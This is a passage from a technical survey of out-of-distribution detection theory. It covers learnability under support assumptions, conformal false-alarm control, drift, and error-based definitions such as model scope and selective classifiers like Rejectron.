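Suppose the supports are disjoint and q is smooth with known constants C and γ. Then q is zero on the support of P and at most Cr^γ at a distance r from it, so a detector that accepts everything within a small distance r of a training point accepts at most a small fraction of outliers. For example, let C = γ = 1 and r = 0.005, and let the support of P fit in an interval of length 10. The accepted readings then cover a length of at most 10.01, where q is at most 0.005, so the detector misses at most about 5% of outliers.

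If p is the smooth density instead, p must be low near every outlier. The detector divides the space into small cells and accepts only inputs in cells with many training points, because p is too high there for an outlier to be nearby. This version of the low-likelihood rule accepts almost no outliers but flags ordinary inputs from sparse cells.

In both cases detection is non-uniformly learnable, and it is uniformly learnable if the support of P has a known maximum diameter. Smoothness rules out the very narrow gaps that made detection impossible in the previous section. With C = γ = 1, a density needs a distance of at least 2 to fall from 1 to 0 and rise back to 1. A sensor stuck at one value violates the assumption about q because its readings have no density.

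The theorem does not automatically cover the Gaussian, beta and exponential distributions that Garov and Chaudhuri describe as smooth enough for suitable parameters. A Gaussian P has unlimited support, so no Q can have a support disjoint from it, and an exponential density jumps at zero.

### Convex supports

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the support of P is convex, it contains the convex hull of every training sample. If the support of the outlier distribution is disjoint from that of P, a detector that accepts exactly the points in the hull therefore never misses an outlier.

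When each input is a single reading, the hull of N samples from P is the interval from the smallest to the largest. A new draw from P falls outside this interval with probability at most 2/(N+1), so detection is uniformly learnable.

In two dimensions, the hull detector can fail even when the support is convex. Let P put 99% of its probability evenly on a circle and 1% evenly inside it, so its support is the whole disc. The hull of a sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at sampled points, so the detector flags at least 99% of new draws from P, however large the sample.

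No other algorithm solves this problem. To avoid false alarms, a detector has to accept most of the circle. Now cut a thin sliver off the disc with a straight line. Let P′ be P restricted to the rest of the disc, and let Q always produce one point on the missing arc. The support of P′ is still convex and excludes that point. If the sliver is thin enough, a sample from P′ almost certainly looks like one from P, so the algorithm again accepts most of the circle. Averaged over the possible positions of the sliver, it usually accepts the outlier too. (Garov and Chaudhuri's version moves the sliver's probability to a point outside the disc, which makes the support non-convex. Restricting P to the rest of the disc avoids this.)

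Requiring P to have a density removes the problem, because the boundary of a convex set has zero volume and so zero probability. The hull then eventually covers almost all of P. If P is uniform on a disc, the hull of 1,000 samples leaves out about 3.4% of the disc on average.

Even then, no single sample size works for every P. For example, a million tiny spots could sit at the corners of a regular polygon, with P putting nearly all its probability on half of them and Q on the other half. The convex hull of P's spots contains none of Q's, so the supports can be convex and disjoint, yet 1,000 samples give almost no information about which unseen spots belong to P.

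Convexity is also doubtful for photographs. The average of two cat pictures looks like a double exposure, which P may never produce. Balestriero and colleagues also found that the convex hull of a real training set excludes almost every new image.

### Finite inputs, finite candidates and bounded densities

If there are only k possible inputs and the supports are disjoint, a detector that accepts only the inputs in its training sample has an expected false alarm rate below k/(eN) after N samples, where e is about 2.718. For a million possible inputs, 7.4 million samples guarantee an expected rate below 5%.

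Fang and colleagues show that this requires a very flexible class of detectors. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, and the class includes a detector that accepts everything and, for each input, a detector that flags it. Detection is then learnable under risk for all disjoint pairs only if the class contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that flags everything. They also prove that a fully connected network can be made large enough for detection to be learnable for all disjoint pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy that condition, but there are so many possible images that the theorem gives no guarantee at realistic sample sizes.

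A different result applies when P comes from a finite list of candidates. If inputs are bounded, detection is learnable under risk exactly when the compatibility condition holds. This condition requires each P to have a single detector that is close to optimal for every Q allowed with that P. A large sample identifies P, and the algorithm returns the matching detector. For example, if P is uniform either between 0 and 1 or between 0.5 and 1.5, 20 readings fail to identify P only if they all fall between 0.5 and 1, which has a probability of about one in a million.

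The theorem assumes a finite list of complete distributions. Fang and colleagues motivate this assumption by noting that researchers have only finitely many datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But each dataset is a sample that infinitely many distributions could have produced.

Another of their theorems assumes that an equal mixture of P and Q has a density between 1/b and b throughout a region of finite volume. The class of detectors must also have limited complexity and contain a perfect detector for every pair. P and Q then divide the whole region between them, and a short argument shows why this helps:

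1. Among the detectors that accept all the training points, choose one that accepts the smallest volume. With enough data, its false alarm rate is at most some small ε.
2. In P's part of the region, p is at least 2/b, so the wrongly flagged part has a volume of at most bε/2.
3. The chosen detector accepts no more volume in total than the perfect one, so it wrongly accepts a volume of at most bε/2 in Q's part.
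4. There q is at most 2b, so the miss rate is at most b²ε.

With b = 2 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector misses at most 4% of outliers. The assumption excludes faint tails in P and outliers concentrated at a single point.

The table summarizes the results for risk. Garov and Chaudhuri proved the results in the first five rows, and Fang and colleagues proved those in the last three, for suitable classes of detectors.

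| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | Only with a limit on the diameter of P's support |
| Disjoint supports, smooth p or smooth q | Yes | Only with a limit on the diameter of P's support |
| Disjoint supports, P's support convex | Only for single readings | Only for single readings |
| Disjoint and convex as above, and P has a density | Yes | Only for single readings |
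| Disjoint supports, finitely many possible inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Finitely many candidates for P, compatibility | Yes | Yes |
| Bounded mixture density, perfect detector in the class | Yes | Yes |

### Gaussian mixtures

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, do without disjoint supports by assuming specific shapes for P and Q. Each class in P is a Gaussian cloud around its own centre, and all the clouds have the same shape and are equally common. Their score, GEM, is

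log Σ exp(−dᵢ²/2),

where dᵢ is the distance from x to the centre of class i, measured in standard deviations of the cloud. This equals log p(x) plus a constant, so flagging low values is the low-likelihood rule. The developer has to estimate only the centres and the shared shape.

For their guarantee, Morteza and Li assume that outliers form a Gaussian cloud of the same shape around another centre. They prove that the average of the sum inside the logarithm approaches zero for outliers as that centre moves away from all the classes. This result only covers the average, but for a single class we can calculate the detection rate directly. With the outlier centre 10 standard deviations away and a false alarm rate of 5%, GEM catches over 99% of outliers in 100 dimensions, about 89% in 512 and about 70% in 1,000. The rate falls because the random variation in distance grows with the dimension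 while the shift stays the same. Morteza and Li's simulations show the same decline.

The guarantee does not cover a narrow cloud of outliers near a class centre, which the low-likelihood rule misses. GEM's results on real images were mixed. With CIFAR-100 as P and a threshold that let 95% of its images pass, GEM let 57% of outliers pass, compared with 74% for the energy score. A simpler score that uses only the nearest centre did as well as GEM. With CIFAR-10 as P, GEM let 37% of outliers pass and the energy score 33%.

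### Unlabelled inputs from use

Instead of restricting Q in advance, a developer can learn about it from data. Auxiliary outlier datasets help if they resemble the real outliers, but a deployed model also receives the real ones, mixed with ordinary inputs. The density of this unlabelled mixture is m(x) = (1−π)p(x) + πq(x), so

m(x)/p(x) = (1−π) + π q(x)/p(x).

If π is above zero, m/p rises with the likelihood ratio q/p, so both rank inputs in the same order. The developer can therefore obtain the best ranking for Q without knowing Q or π. Blanchard, Lee and Scott use this idea in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010), where a classifier learns to separate the training sample from the unlabelled sample, subject to a chosen false alarm rate.

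Let P be the standard normal distribution and π = 0.1. If the outliers come from the narrower distribution N(0, 0.1²), the ratio m/p is 1.51 at x = 0.1 and 0.90 at x = 3. If they come from N(4, 1), the ratio is 0.90 at x = 0.1 and 6.36 at x = 3. We can therefore use the unlabelled data to tell which of the two inputs is more suspicious, which we could not do from P alone.

They also solve the problem of the missing number m, which Q always produces and P never does. With π = 0.1, 1,000 unlabelled inputs contain about 100 copies of m, while ordinary numbers seldom appear more than once.

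The method needs enough outliers in the unlabelled sample, and future outliers have to come from the same Q. With π = 0.01, 1,000 inputs contain only about ten outliers. If Q is as varied as in the million-input example, those ten give little information about the rest.

The ranking does not require π, but the posterior probability that an input is an outlier does, and even unlimited data may not determine π. Suppose 10% of uploads are photographs of airplanes and the rest are of cats and dogs. The same mixture results whether the outlier share π is 10% and Q produces only airplanes, or π is 20% and Q produces airplanes half the time and photographs from P the other half.

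The smallest outlier share consistent with p and m is one minus the lowest value of m/p. This equals the true π only if q/p comes arbitrarily close to zero somewhere. For P = N(0,1) and Q = N(0, 2²), q/p never falls below 0.5, so if the true π is 0.2, the data are consistent with any share from 0.1 upwards.

*Medix* first picks out likely outliers from the mixture, then trains a detector on them. For each unlabelled input, it computes the gradient of a classifier's loss, which is the direction in which that input would push the model's parameters. It repeatedly drops the inputs whose removal brings the median gradient closest to the average gradient for the training data.

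The paper proves that an ideal version of this filter wrongly discards at most a share π/(1−π) of the ordinary inputs, plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows. At π = 0.1, the limit is 11%. But the ideal filter keeps as many inputs as there are ordinary ones, so it discards one ordinary input for each outlier it keeps. Any filter that keeps that many inputs satisfies the bound, including one that discards inputs at random, which would lose 10% of the ordinary inputs at π = 0.1. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. With CIFAR-100 as P, and a threshold that let 95% of its images pass, the share of outliers that passed was 41 percentage points lower than for KNN+, a nearest-neighbour detector that uses no unlabelled mixture. It was only 1.3 points lower than for WOODS, an earlier method that does use one.

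### Drift or outliers

Unlabelled data are harder to interpret if P can change. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner, ordinary scans may get higher outlier scores. A detector could use the incoming scans to adjust its threshold, but it would have to distinguish this drift from an influx of outliers. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compares two situations with identical unlabelled data to prove that this can be impossible.

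Suppose the target false alarm rate is 10%, and consider 1,000 incoming inputs:

- **Outliers:** P is unchanged and produces 900 inputs, of which about 90 have scores in the top 10% of P's range of scores. The other 100 inputs are outliers whose scores follow the same distribution as those 90.
- **Drift:** There are no outliers. P has changed so that about 190 of its 1,000 inputs now fall in that top range.

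The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so the detector behaves the same way. To keep its false alarm rate at 10% under drift, it can flag at most 100 of the 190 high-scoring inputs. If 100 of those inputs are instead outliers, it catches only about 53% of them, because their scores look like those of the other 90. A developer with labels could flag all 190, catch every outlier and still have a false alarm rate of 10%.

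In general, the detection rate in the first case is at most

a / (π + a(1−π)).

For a = 0.1, the limit is 92% at π = 0.01, 69% at π = 0.05 and 53% at π = 0.1. The limit applies to this worst-case pair. Outliers that look less like ordinary inputs can be easier to detect.

Balachandran also proposes a way to limit false alarms. If outliers make up at most a share π̄ of incoming inputs, the detector flags no more than a share a(1−π̄) of all inputs. Even if every flagged input came from P, the false alarm rate would be at most a. For a = 0.1 and π̄ = 0.05, the detector flags up to 9.5% of inputs. The developer has to set π̄ by policy or estimate it under a further assumption, because unlabelled data cannot confirm that π̄ is high enough.

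Across Balachandran's 96 combinations of models and datasets, thresholds chosen on training data had an average false alarm rate of 19.4% instead of the intended 10%. In 1,695 test runs with substantial drift, the corrected method's false alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. The method's median detection rate was 67% of the rate for a threshold chosen with labelled data.

Some adaptive detectors can also corrupt their own reference data, because they store incoming inputs that look like outliers and compare later inputs with them. When outliers were few and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the stored inputs were ordinary, and the AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Each wrongly stored input made similar ordinary inputs look more like outliers, so the detector stored those too. Balachandran breaks this cycle by judging new entries only against a fixed set of in-distribution data.

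### False alarm control without assumptions about outliers

A fixed set of in-distribution data can also guarantee a false alarm rate whatever Q is. The developer sets aside n calibration inputs from P that played no part in training the score. For a new input x with score s(x), the conformal p-value is

(1 + number of calibration inputs scoring at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if the p-value of x is at most a. With 999 calibration inputs and a = 0.05, it flags x if at most 49 of them score at least as high as x, because exactly 49 gives a p-value of (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.05.

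The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and a new ordinary input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same P satisfy this. Without ties, the new input is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top 50. Ties can only reduce the false alarm rate. The argument uses no assumption about the shape of P or the quality of the score.

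The 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. If no scores are tied, the actual rate for one set of 999 will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. Drift breaks exchangeability and can make the rate much higher.

Conformal p-values do not guarantee any detection rate. For example, if the score is the same for every input, every p-value is 1 and the detector flags nothing. By the mixture argument, no score can guarantee a detection rate above a for every Q.

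Balachandran's experiments show that a detector can keep its false alarm rate below the target while missing almost all outliers. The detector used conformal p-values and had a target false alarm rate of 10%. An attacker moved the outliers towards their nearest in-distribution neighbours in feature space. With no movement, the average false alarm rate was 5.8% and the detection rate was 61.5%. When the attacker moved the outliers three-quarters of the way, the false alarm rate was 4.5% and the detection rate was 0.4%.

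## Counting an input as in-distribution when the model classifies it correctly

The approaches so far try to determine whether an input came from P or Q, with the help of added assumptions or data. Guérin and colleagues argue that a detector should instead flag the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, since wrong labels are what can cause harm. They see detecting draws from Q as only a stand-in for this task.

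Let f be the classifier in use, and let Ω(x) be the true label of x. The model scope of f is the set

{x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

An input counts as in-distribution if it lies in this set, and the detector should flag everything else.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose nearly the same target and call it model-specific. They give a labelled example (x, y) the target +1 if f(x) = y and −1 otherwise. Their target differs slightly because it depends on the example's own label, so two identical images with different labels can have different targets. In their survey, Yang and colleagues mention a looser version, in which the detector should flag samples "to which the model cannot or does not want to generalize".

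Two related definitions replace the single correct label with something else:

- **Model agreement.** Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, considers many models trained with different random seeds or designs. An input is in-distribution if it has a true label, the models' predictions are close to each other, and their estimates of their own uncertainty are reliable. In Valentin's example, a model estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway, and an eagle appears in one corner. The training pictures contained no eagles, so P could not have produced this one, but a good model should still estimate the position correctly.
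- **Prediction error.** Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, study models that predict physical quantities, such as the flow of a fluid. These predictions are never exactly right, so an acceptable prediction is one whose error is below a tolerance that the user chooses.

### Four inputs under two definitions

The table compares model scope with the source definition, under which an outlier is a draw from Q. It uses the cat-and-dog classifier as its example and assumes the developer counts artificially brightened photographs as draws from Q.

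| Input | Classifier's label | Source definition | Model scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | Cat | Pass | Pass |
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | Dog | Pass | Flag |
| Brightened photograph of a cat | Cat | Flag | Pass |
| Airplane | Dog | Flag | Flag |

The definitions agree on the airplane because a classifier without an "airplane" label cannot classify one correctly. They disagree about the misclassified cat and the brightened cat. The LaPerm, the rare breed that P sometimes produces, counts as in-distribution under model scope only if the classifier labels it correctly.

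Guérin and colleagues illustrate the third row with a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original test images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. Nobody can say at which factor the images stop belonging to the training distribution. At a factor of two, a detector that flags every image discards correct labels for about 80% of them, while one that passes every image lets through wrong labels for about 20%.

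Like *COOkeD*, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts changed images of familiar classes as in-distribution. Averly and Chao point out that a detector should accept all of these images only if the classifier labels them all correctly, and reject them all only if it labels them all wrongly. If the classifier labels only some of them correctly, then under model scope those are in-distribution and the rest are out-of-distribution.

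### Overlapping supports

Suppose again that P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. A reading of 0.9 could come from either, so by the overlap bound, no detector can identify the source of readings without error.

Now suppose the true label is "high" for readings above 0.8 and "low" for the rest, while the classifier outputs "high" for readings above 0.7. The classifier is wrong only for readings above 0.7 and up to 0.8. A detector that flags exactly those readings makes no errors, whatever Q and the outlier share π are.

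This definition works because the true label is a fixed function of the input. The correct verdict then depends only on the input and the classifier, so the input 0.9 should pass whichever source it came from. The mixture argument no longer applies, because it relied on the correct verdict for the same input changing with the source. A one-to-one change of coordinates doesn't affect the verdict either, since it cannot turn a correct label into a wrong one.

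A detector's error rates still depend on which inputs occur. Suppose the classifier mislabels only the readings from 0.7 to 0.8, and the detector flags only those from 0.7 to 0.75. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the detector catches half of the classifier's errors, and 5% of all inputs pass with a wrong label. If all inputs fall between 0.75 and 0.8, it catches none, and every input passes with a wrong label. The developer can therefore define the right verdict without Q, but needs to know something about future inputs to predict how often an imperfect detector will fail.

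### How many errors a perfect source detector misses

Guérin and colleagues measured how far apart the two targets are in practice. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as in-distribution data and combined each with nine outlier datasets, 27 in all:

- three datasets of new classes;
- three kinds of altered test image (brightened, blurred and pixelated);
- three kinds of adversarial attack, which alter images deliberately to make the classifier fail.

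With two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, this gave 54 test cases. They first used the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect source detector, which flagged every outlier and passed every in-distribution image. They then calculated its recall, the share of the classifier's errors that it flagged, and its precision, the share of flagged images that the classifier had misclassified.

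In the 18 cases with new classes, precision was always 1, because a classifier cannot label a new class correctly. The median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of these cases more than 7% of the errors went undetected. Recall was lower for altered images and attacks. Precision also fell, because the classifier still labelled many of those images correctly.

For new classes, the recall follows directly from the classifier's error rate on P, which we can call e. The perfect source detector catches all the new-class images and none of the errors on P, so its recall is

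π / (π + (1−π)e).

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) gives accuracies for the same pretrained networks, including 93% on CIFAR-10 and 73% on CIFAR-100 for DenseNet. With equal numbers of in-distribution and new-class images, the formula gives a recall of 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.79 for CIFAR-100.

The benchmark's equal mix favours source detection. If only 1% of inputs came from new classes, the perfect source detector would catch 13% of the CIFAR-10 network's errors, because most errors would occur on ordinary images.

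### Choosing and training an error detector

Guérin and colleagues next compared six real detectors on all 54 cases, ranking them on how well they identified outliers and, separately, errors. The two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, for example, had the highest recall for errors but not for outliers. A developer who chooses a detector by its benchmark score for identifying outliers may therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors.

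Each of the five detectors that needed a threshold used the one with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. This favours all five, since a developer without examples of future errors cannot find that threshold. Dang and colleagues tested ways to set a threshold with and without examples of the threat the detector would face. In 116 of their 864 early runs, maximizing F1 produced a detector that flagged every test input. They attribute this to unbalanced data. If 90% of the examples used to set a threshold are errors, flagging everything has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95, which is hard to beat. They then tried rebalancing the examples and replacing F1 with another measure.

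Guérin and colleagues also suggest changing how developers train detectors. Developers usually fit a detector to all the training images, including any that the classifier gets wrong. This is reasonable under the source definition, because the misclassified images also came from P, but under model scope they are examples of what the detector should flag.

Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the training images' features and flags any new image that falls outside them. Suppose the correctly classified cats have values between 1 and 2 on some feature, and one misclassified image has the value 5. Including that image stretches the box to cover everything from 1 to 5, so the method would no longer flag a new image for having the value 4.

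The ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Removing misclassified training images before fitting Outside-the-Box nevertheless raised its average recall over the 54 cases from 0.75 to 0.77, a small gain but consistent across cases (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). Its average precision fell very slightly but still rounded to 0.68. The test covered only this detector, which was chosen because it needs no threshold.

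### Two labelling rules that fit the same data

The model scope definition doesn't use Q, but it does use the true labels, which the developer knows only for the training data. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, the true label is A below 0.5 and B from 0.5 to 1, and the classifier has learned this perfectly. It also labels the reading 2 as B. The developer can't tell from samples of P whether that is correct, because two rules can give the same label to every reading between 0 and 1 but different labels to 2.

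The general proof, for two possible labels, is as follows:

1. Take any labelling rule. Let a second rule agree with it on the support of P and give the opposite label everywhere else.
2. The labelled training data have the same distribution under both rules, and any unlabelled test inputs do too. The developer therefore has no way to tell the rules apart, and any training method produces the same classifier and the same detector under both.
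3. Outside the support, the classifier is right under one rule exactly where it is wrong under the other.
4. The detector's verdict on any such input is therefore correct under one rule and incorrect under the other.

For inputs outside the support, the detector's error rates under the two rules add up to one, so at least one of them is 50% or more. If the classifier is right about some of these inputs and wrong about others, the two AUROCs also add up to one, because switching rules swaps the inputs it gets right with the ones it gets wrong. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 under the first rule has 0.1 under the second, so no detector is guaranteed to beat chance on these inputs.

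Knowing P exactly does not help. When the supports are disjoint, flagging every input outside P's support detects the source perfectly. It also catches every classification error outside the support, but it discards every correct answer there too. The detector of Raonić and colleagues has a similar limitation. It uses a diffusion model trained on pairs of inputs and true outputs to estimate the joint likelihood of an input and the model's prediction for it, and flags low values. In tests on equations for waves and fluids, low likelihoods were associated with large errors. But they derive this link from a heuristic argument and do not guarantee it, and where there are no training pairs, the likelihood should be low whether the prediction is right or wrong.

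If the labelling rule can be anything, the proof also applies to any input inside the support that is missing from the training sample. However, a developer can use held-out labelled inputs from P to measure how often the classifier and the detector fail inside the support, but not outside it.

### When the labels themselves change

Even estimating a classifier's overall accuracy on new data requires assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy on a new distribution is identifiable only when the training distribution, the new inputs and the assumptions together determine each input's label probabilities under the new distribution.

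The problem can arise without any unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier sees only whether an animal has pointed ears, and answers "cat" if it does and "dog" if it doesn't. In training, cats and dogs are equally common, and 90% of the cats and 40% of the dogs have pointed ears, so 65% of all the animals do. In use, this share rises to 80%. There are two simple explanations:

- The chance that an animal with pointed ears is a cat has stayed the same, and likewise for floppy ears. The classifier's accuracy is then 73%.
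- Cats have become more common, making up 80% of the animals, and each species looks as it did before. The accuracy is then 84%.

Unlabelled inputs cannot show which of these explanations is correct, because both produce the same share of pointed ears. Anyone estimating accuracy has to assume one of them.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) similarly notes that when an adversary chooses the test inputs, meaningful learning requires some relationship between the training and test labels. The guarantees below assume that a single labelling rule applies to both.

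### Abstaining where the rule is undetermined

A selective classifier may abstain from labelling some inputs, which is the same as flagging them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that selective classifiers can make few errors on any Q if the labelling rule stays the same, the rule belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension, and the developer has unlabelled test inputs from Q.

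Suppose the developer knows that readings inside some interval are positive and all others are negative. The training data have positives at 2, 3 and 5 and negatives at 0 and 8. Every reading from 2 to 5 must be positive, and every reading that is 0 or below, or 8 or above, must be negative. Only readings between 0 and 2 or between 5 and 8 are undetermined. A classifier that abstains on those readings never makes an error, whatever Q is. It also accepts a reading of −100, which a source detector would probably flag.

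If all the training readings are negative, the positive interval could lie in any gap between them, and abstaining in every gap would mean abstaining on almost everything. The classifier can use the unlabelled test inputs to choose fewer gaps. Suppose there are 10,000 training readings and 1,000 test readings, and the classifier abstains in every gap that holds more than 10 test readings and answers "negative" everywhere else. The true interval lies in a single gap, so the classifier makes at most 10 errors, or 1% of the test readings. At most 90 gaps can hold more than 10 test readings. If P has a density, the 90 most probable of the 10,001 gaps hold about 5% of P on average, so the classifier seldom abstains on ordinary inputs.

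Goldwasser and colleagues generalize this idea in an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a classifier h from the known class that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree, and go back to step 2.
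4. Otherwise stop, and use h on all inputs that remain.

The true labelling rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training data. If h misclassified more than a share ε of all test inputs among those still accepted, step 2 would find at least that much disagreement and the algorithm would continue. When it stops, that share is therefore at most ε. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training input and, by a standard argument based on VC dimension, it also rejects few new inputs from P.

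Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, so with a million labelled training inputs and a million unlabelled test inputs, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the classifier rejects at most 1.5% of new inputs from P, and that at most 3.1% of new inputs from Q are accepted with a wrong label. With 10,000 inputs of each kind, the limits are 13% and 26%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits wrong answers on Q and rejections on P, but not unnecessary rejections on Q. Rejectron may reject an input that h would have labelled correctly, so it does not recover the model scope. The share of Q it rejects is at most the share of P it rejects plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If the supports of P and Q are disjoint, that distance is 1 and Rejectron may reject everything from Q.

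Although Q doesn't affect whether h classifies an input correctly, it does affect whether Rejectron rejects that input, because rejection depends on the other test inputs. The algorithm can therefore handle an attacker who finds one misclassified image and submits thousands of near-copies, since the copies form a suspicious cluster even if each one looks ordinary by itself.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters, then made two test sets in which half the images were new images of those letters. They filled the rest of the first set with capitals and the rest of the second with 3,000 near-copies of one misclassified image for each letter, with a single pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a selective classifier that does not use test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals but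 failed on the near-copies. A simplified version of their own approach had a low error rate on both sets and rejected few ordinary letters in either.

That simplified version trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from unlabelled test inputs and rejects the inputs that look most like test inputs. It is therefore a source detector of the kind Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed. It worked because the letter classifiers made few errors on P (1.3% for the neural network and 3.6% for the other model), so nearly all the errors that mattered came from Q.

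### The cost of abstaining

Abstaining sometimes has a known cost, such as paying a doctor to read a scan. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, count an error as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a smaller loss c. Their algorithm chooses where to abstain so as to minimize the worst-case average loss on the test inputs, taken over every labelling rule in the class that fits the training data.

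With n training inputs, n test inputs and VC dimension d, the expected loss is at most

c × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

For c = 0.1, a total variation distance of 0.2, d = 2 and n = 100,000, the limit is 0.0207. Abstaining where P and Q differ accounts for 0.02 of this, so if P and Q are the same, the limit is 0.0007. A developer who knew both distributions could do little better.

This rule is less cautious than abstaining wherever the label is undetermined. Kalai and Kanade warn that the more cautious approach can lead to abstaining on every test input, even when P = Q. When there are many inputs, the label of each can be technically undetermined even though no single rule in the class would make the classifier wrong about more than a few of them.

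### Imperfect rules and computing time

Real labels rarely follow any simple rule exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both the training and the test inputs, no method can guarantee that its error rate on Q and its rejection rate on P are both below √(η/8). For η = 0.1%, this limit is about 1.1%.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the sharpest known guarantee for an efficient algorithm in this setting. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on 0.1% of training inputs and 0.2% of test inputs, and the classifier may reject 5% of P. The limit on accepted errors is then

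0.2% + (0.1% + 0.1%)/0.05 = 4.2%,

plus a margin that shrinks with more data. Errors on the training distribution count 20 times over because Q may concentrate on the inputs where they occur.

Rejectron also relies on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, which is computationally hard even for some very simple classes. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that, without assumptions about P, the task gets no easier if the algorithm may reject a whole test set instead of single inputs. An efficient algorithm for either task can be turned into one for the other. For halfspaces, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, both tasks are at least as hard as a long-standing problem in learning theory for which they knew of no efficient solution.

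Developers can get around this in two ways. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for halfspaces that, before receiving the test set, can query labels for inputs it selects. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead assume that P has a known, convenient form, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bit strings, and make no such assumption about Q.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to agents that learn by imitating an expert and can hand control back to the expert in an unfamiliar environment. It reaches the same conclusion, that guarantees under arbitrary change require either structural assumptions or permission to abstain.

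### Inputs without a clear label

Model scope is only as clear as the true labels, though Guérin and colleagues describe it as unambiguous. They themselves ask whether one heavily brightened picture of a dog still shows a dog. If people can't agree on that, they can't say whether the classifier is right.

Labels can also be random given the input. If 60% of the animals that produce a certain blurred image are cats and the classifier answers "cat", passing the image is wrong 40% of the time and flagging it is wrong 60% of the time, so some error is unavoidable. The better verdict also depends on the source. If Q contains more dogs, the same image may usually show a dog, in which case flagging it is better.

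A developer can handle the first case by flagging inputs that have no true label, as Valentin does. In the second case, the detector can target the probability that the classifier is wrong. If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, the detector should flag an input when that probability exceeds 0.1. This target is workable, but estimating the probability for inputs from Q requires assumptions about how their labels relate to the training labels.

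### A target that changes with every model

Retraining a classifier changes which inputs it classifies correctly, so a detector that worked for the old version may fail for the new one. Averly and Chao compared two ImageNet classifiers with the same basic design, ResNet50. One had standard training, and the other came from CLIP, which was trained on much more varied data. The table gives their accuracy on four sets of images from ImageNet classes.

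| Test images | Standard ResNet50 | CLIP ResNet50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNetV2, photographs collected about ten years later | 72.4% | 59.5% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet-R, images in other styles | 36.2% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet-A, images chosen because classifiers got them wrong | 0.0% | 22.8% |

The two models' accuracies on ImageNet-R differ by 24 percentage points, so under this definition at least 24% of the images are in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for the other. A benchmark therefore cannot provide one fixed list of images that every model should flag.

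Because this definition depends on the model, it suits someone protecting a particular one. Flagging all of ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution would discard correct answers for 61% of the images with CLIP but only 36% with the standard model. But the developer has to retest the detector on labelled data after every model update.

A fixed target is more useful when the source of the inputs matters. If a camera is failing and its pictures are slowly getting brighter, the classifier may still label most of them correctly for a while, and a perfect error detector would not flag those pictures. Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate how likely it is that an input comes from a different source than the training data. They also note that designers try to make classifiers insensitive to harmless changes in appearance, so a classifier's outputs are poorly suited to detecting such changes. A developer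 who needs warnings about both classification errors and changes in source can run two detectors.

### Correct answers by luck

A ten-class classifier that guesses at random on badly corrupted images will classify about 10% of them correctly. This definition counts those images as in-distribution, although nobody should rely on the classifier's answers to similar images. Accepting a correct guess does no harm in itself, but a detector cannot distinguish the correct guesses from the wrong ones.

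Definitions based on agreement among models exclude most of these cases. If ten models guess independently among ten classes, the chance that they all give the same answer is one in a billion. Valentin argues on similar grounds that an input should not count as in-distribution if only one model with one exact set of parameters handles it well.

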